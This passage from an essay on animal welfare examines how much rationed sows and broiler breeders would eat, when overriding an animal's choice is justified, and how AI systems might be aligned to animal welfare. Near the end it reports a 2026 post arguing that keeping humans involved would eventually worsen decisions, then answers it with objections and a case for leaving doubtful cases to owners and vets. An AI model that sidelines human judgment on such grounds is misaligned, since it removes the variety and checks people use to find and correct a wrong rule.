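*Trough half empty* (Read, Baxter and colleagues, 2020) measured how much more pregnant sows would eat if they could. The 47 sows lived in small groups with straw bedding and individual feeding stalls. For three days they got their normal ration, which was 2.5 kilograms a day for nearly all of them. For the next three days, they were offered that amount four times a day. They ate an average of 5.67 kilograms a day, so the normal ration was only 44% of what they wanted.

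Animals that have gone hungry may eat unusually large amounts at first, and these sows ate most on the first day of extra food. On the third day, they ate 5.22 kilograms, and the ration would be 48% of that. Even on the first day, only seven sows finished all 10 kilograms offered, so the limit made little difference. Over the three days, one sow ate only 10.6 kilograms and another 28.2, so the same ration may leave some sows much hungrier than others.

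The sows also behaved differently with extra food. The table compares their behaviour on the last day of the ration and the third day of extra food, during a half-hour after breakfast and another in the afternoon.

| Share of observations | Ration, after breakfast | Extra food, after breakfast | Ration, afternoon | Extra food, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Nosing straw, floor or equipment | 35% | 7% | 3% | 4% |
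| Chewing, mostly straw | 13% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

After breakfast, the rationed sows behaved as if they were still looking for food. By the afternoon, most of the difference between the two feeding levels had gone. The sows may have become less hungry, or they may have learned that no more food was coming. Every sow had the ration first and the extra food later, so getting used to the new pen could also have made them calmer by the time they had extra food. But that wouldn't explain why they ate twice their ration.

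The researchers stopped the free feeding after three days, partly to avoid the health problems it could cause in the long term. The sows had already gained nearly 8 kilograms each on average, though some of that was presumably food still in the gut. Dawkins's two questions are whether animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. Read and colleagues conclude that for these sows, the answer can't be yes to both.

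Broiler breeders, the parents of chickens raised for meat, face a more severe version of the problem. Their offspring grow extremely fast and are usually killed within about seven weeks, before many of the long-term effects of their growth can appear. The breeders carry the same genes but have to survive for more than a year and reproduce. If they eat freely, they become obese, go lame, die sooner and lay fewer good eggs. While they are growing, their ration is commonly estimated at a quarter to a third of what they would choose to eat.

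Someone who judges welfare by health would keep rationing these animals. A hedonist would have to compare months of daily hunger with the pain of lameness and disease, and it isn't obvious which is worse. Imagining what a well-informed sow would want doesn't help much, since she would face the same comparison. Someone who judges welfare by choice, with Nicol's exception for severe harm to health, would feed her more, up to the point where her health was in serious danger. This would improve on her present ration only if she could eat noticeably more before then.

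Changing the food could let an animal eat more without taking in more energy. *'Freedom from hunger' and preventing obesity* (2009), by Rick D'Eath and colleagues, considers reducing either the quantity of an animal's food or its quality. Bulkier food has less energy per kilogram. If a sow's food had 44% as much energy per kilogram as her present food, she could eat 5.67 kilograms a day instead of 2.5 for the same energy. She would also spend more of her day eating. The rationed sows finished their food in about 18 minutes, but the same sows spent 52 minutes a day eating when they had extra food.

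A sow who has filled her stomach with bulky food may still be hungry if it gave her too little energy. She might also eat more of it to make up for its poor quality. Researchers could test whether she is still hungry by measuring how hard she will work for ordinary food after a bulky meal. Read and colleagues report evidence that some kinds of fibre, especially those that dissolve and ferment in the gut, may help sows feel full. Straw is mostly insoluble fibre, so it may help less.

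European Union law already requires farmers to give pregnant sows enough bulky or high-fibre food to satisfy their hunger and need to chew. But it doesn't specify the type or amount of fibre, and people in the UK often assume that straw bedding is enough. The sows in the experiment had straw and still ate more than twice their ration.

The other solution is to breed animals that stay healthy when they eat as much as they want. Some slower-growing chickens already need much less feed restriction. Pig breeders have instead selected for faster-growing piglets, which can become very large sows. Sows are about 50% heavier than they were 30 years earlier, and over 20 years the average number of piglets born alive in a Danish litter rose from 11.2 to 16.3.

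Franks's example of a sow engineered to like a tiny stall doesn't count against breeding animals with smaller appetites if they also need less food. The sow still lacks space and company, whereas a pig that needs and wants less food isn't missing anything. A better comparison is Labradors with a gene variant that makes them hungry even though they need less food. Breeding out that variant would bring their appetite closer to their needs.

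Better breeding won't help the sows alive today, so farmers still have to ration their feed. But the pig industry bred sows that need rationing, so it can't justify both the breeding and the rationing by pointing out that these sows would become ill if they ate freely. Breeding pigs that grow more slowly would make meat more expensive. The increase may be more than people are willing to pay, but that is no reason to say that hunger is good for the sow.

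### How to weigh an override

An owner should consider how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. A box of dark chocolate could kill a small dog, so the owner should stop the dog from eating it, even if the dog would probably survive. A stolen biscuit will almost certainly add a few calories, but that harm is small enough to ignore unless the dog steals one every day.

Whether a mistake can be put right also matters, so a fresh surgical wound calls for more caution than a graze. But overrides can also be irreversible. A vet who amputates a dog's tail because the dog keeps chewing it can't reattach it if boredom turns out to have caused the chewing. When the owner can reverse either decision, it makes sense to try the animal's choice first.

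People should also ask how reliable their prediction is, and question their own competence to decide as well as the animal's. Because of the experiment on littermates, we can be much more confident that overfeeding shortens Labradors' lives than that licking a particular graze will do lasting harm. Vets can often predict what will happen to an animal's body better than they can tell how the animal feels. *Why Keep a Dog and Bark Yourself?* (2018) argues that people should respect an animal's choice when their own ability to decide is in doubt, for example because they don't know what the animal is experiencing.

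Overriding a choice also harms the animal, and how much depends on the animal and on how often it happens. Sorensen would have one terrible day at the vet, but a cat that needs a pill every morning may come to fear the person who gives it. An override does less harm if the animal doesn't notice it. A horse that has never found the grain store doesn't miss the grain, but one that can see it over a locked gate may stand there for hours.

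Changing an animal's situation is often better than struggling with the animal. Vets can treat an itch, and owners can lock up the chocolate or give a bored dog something to do. *Ethics of feeding* (Kasanen et al.) notes that cats feed mainly on small prey and prefer several small meals spread over the day, so an owner can divide the same daily ration into more meals and give the cat more of what it wants without making it fatter.

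The four positions on welfare lead to the same conclusion in many cases, though for different reasons. The table's column for choice includes Nicol's exception for severe harm to health.

| What the animal wants | Choice | Health | Feelings over time | Informed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog wants to eat a box of chocolate | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it |
| A dog is likely to lick open a surgical wound | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it |
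| A hen wants litter that carries no extra risk | Provide it | No objection | Provide it | Provide it |
| A dog licks a shallow graze | Let it lick | Stop it if licking delays healing | Depends on whether relief outweighs soreness | Unclear |
| A sow wants more than her ration | Feed her more, within limits | Keep rationing | Depends on hunger and later illness | Unclear |
| A sow wants bulky food that fills her without making her fat | Provide it | Provide it | Provide it | Provide it |

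An owner or vet who isn't sure which position is right can still act confidently when the positions lead to the same decision. When they don't, a change such as pain relief for the dog with the graze, or bulky food for the sow, may resolve the conflict. Positions that support stopping a dog from licking its stitches can still support different methods, since a stiff collar and a soft suit affect the dog's comfort differently.

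### Who decides

The person who overrides an animal's choice often gains from doing so. *Animal welfare, ethics, economics and productivity*, a lecture on livestock farming, says that people decide what counts as animal welfare, and that social and economic considerations arguably determine how farm animals are treated more than anything else does. A farmer who keeps hens in cages can truthfully say that foxes never get them. The farmer may sincerely mean this, but it is also convenient, and it leaves out how the hens feel about living in a cage.

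Feeding practices suggest that animals are allowed to eat as much as they want only when that suits the people who keep them. According to World Animal Protection's *Diet, Feeding and Animal Welfare*, free feeding is an efficient way to maximise the growth of fast-growing animals, and laboratories often feed rodents freely because it saves labour, even though the rodents may become obese. Broiler breeders go hungry because they would be less productive if they ate freely.

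One test is whether the same person would restrict the animal if it cost them money. Another is whether a gentler method would prevent the same harm. For example, a farmer worried about foxes could build a secure run, then open the door and see whether the hens go out. Hens that have never been outside would need time to get used to it, as Dawkins's battery hens did. It also helps if a vet or inspector who doesn't profit from the decision checks it.

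An AI system could reproduce the biases of the people whose records and opinions it learns from. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) examines image recognition, language models and recommender systems for biases against animals. A system that learned about hens mainly from the egg industry might treat a cage as a safety measure. If the system advised thousands of farms, its authority could make the bias harder to challenge.

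In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), Yip Fai Tse, Adrià Moret, Soenke Ziesche and Peter Singer propose that developers give AI systems at least basic concern for animal welfare. They argue that we should prevent harm to animals when we can do so without significant sacrifice, and recommend policies for companies and governments. They have since explained that they had practical reasons for asking only for basic concern, and that some uses of AI may call for more.

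The proposal would help in the many cases where nobody had considered the animals. But a system with basic concern for welfare would still need evidence on whether a collar prevents more harm than it causes. "Significant costs" could also be a loophole. If higher feed bills count as significant, the principle wouldn't require anyone to help the hungry sows.

A 2026 post from Anima International discusses what an animal-aligned AI should aim at. Possible targets range from broad principles, such as compassion and fairness, to specific outcomes, such as replacing all animal farming with cultivated meat. The author favours giving AI systems a small set of general values and leaving many of the harder, more specific questions to more capable future systems. The author is about 85% confident in the aim of reducing suffering and increasing happiness, but concedes that autonomy might matter more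 than wellbeing.

Overriding an animal's choice for its own good puts its wellbeing ahead of its autonomy. A system designed only to promote wellbeing would stop an animal whenever it predicted a net benefit, however small, while one designed only to respect autonomy might let a dog open its stitches. Compassion doesn't decide between the two aims, because it can lead one person to put a protective collar on the dog and another to take it off.

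Anima International suggests training AI systems on many practical cases that people can agree about, even if they can't agree on the principle. The cases in the table where all four positions agree would be suitable. A system might learn from them to take severe harm seriously and leave harmless choices alone. But it might also learn a cruder rule, such as always following the vet, which would give the same answers in those cases but might give the wrong one for the graze. So developers would need to test the system on cases it hadn't seen.

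Such tests are at an early stage. *Alignment midtraining for animals* introduced one with 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions. Anima International reports that most current models call animal welfare important when asked directly, but differ most in whether they maintain that position when it conflicts with another goal or the user objects. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* also recommends better training data, regulation, and changes to the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. The group led a campaign that got animal welfare into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

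The 2026 post also claimed that keeping humans involved would eventually only make decisions worse. A reader objected that being better at predicting consequences doesn't entitle a machine to choose the goals. The author replied that he had meant areas where people can check the answers, and admitted that the boundary of those areas is blurred. Most decisions about overriding an animal's choice involve some questions people can check and some they can't. A vet can check whether an AI system correctly predicted that a wound would heal in ten days, but nobody can check in the same way whether the relief of licking was worth an extra day of soreness.

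Scale makes a wrong answer to that kind of question more dangerous. Suppose a million owners each decide whether their dog needs a collar, and one in ten gets it wrong. About 100,000 dogs will get the wrong treatment. If one AI system instead decides for all of them by a single rule, with a 5% chance that the rule is wrong for every dog, the expected number of mistakes falls to 50,000, but all million dogs could get the wrong treatment at once. There would then be no dogs treated differently whose outcomes could reveal the mistake. Developers could correct one bad rule more easily than they could correct 100,000 owners, but they would first have to discover that it was wrong. Leaving doubtful cases to owners and vets would preserve some variety in treatment, and comparing how their dogs fared could show when the rule needed to change.
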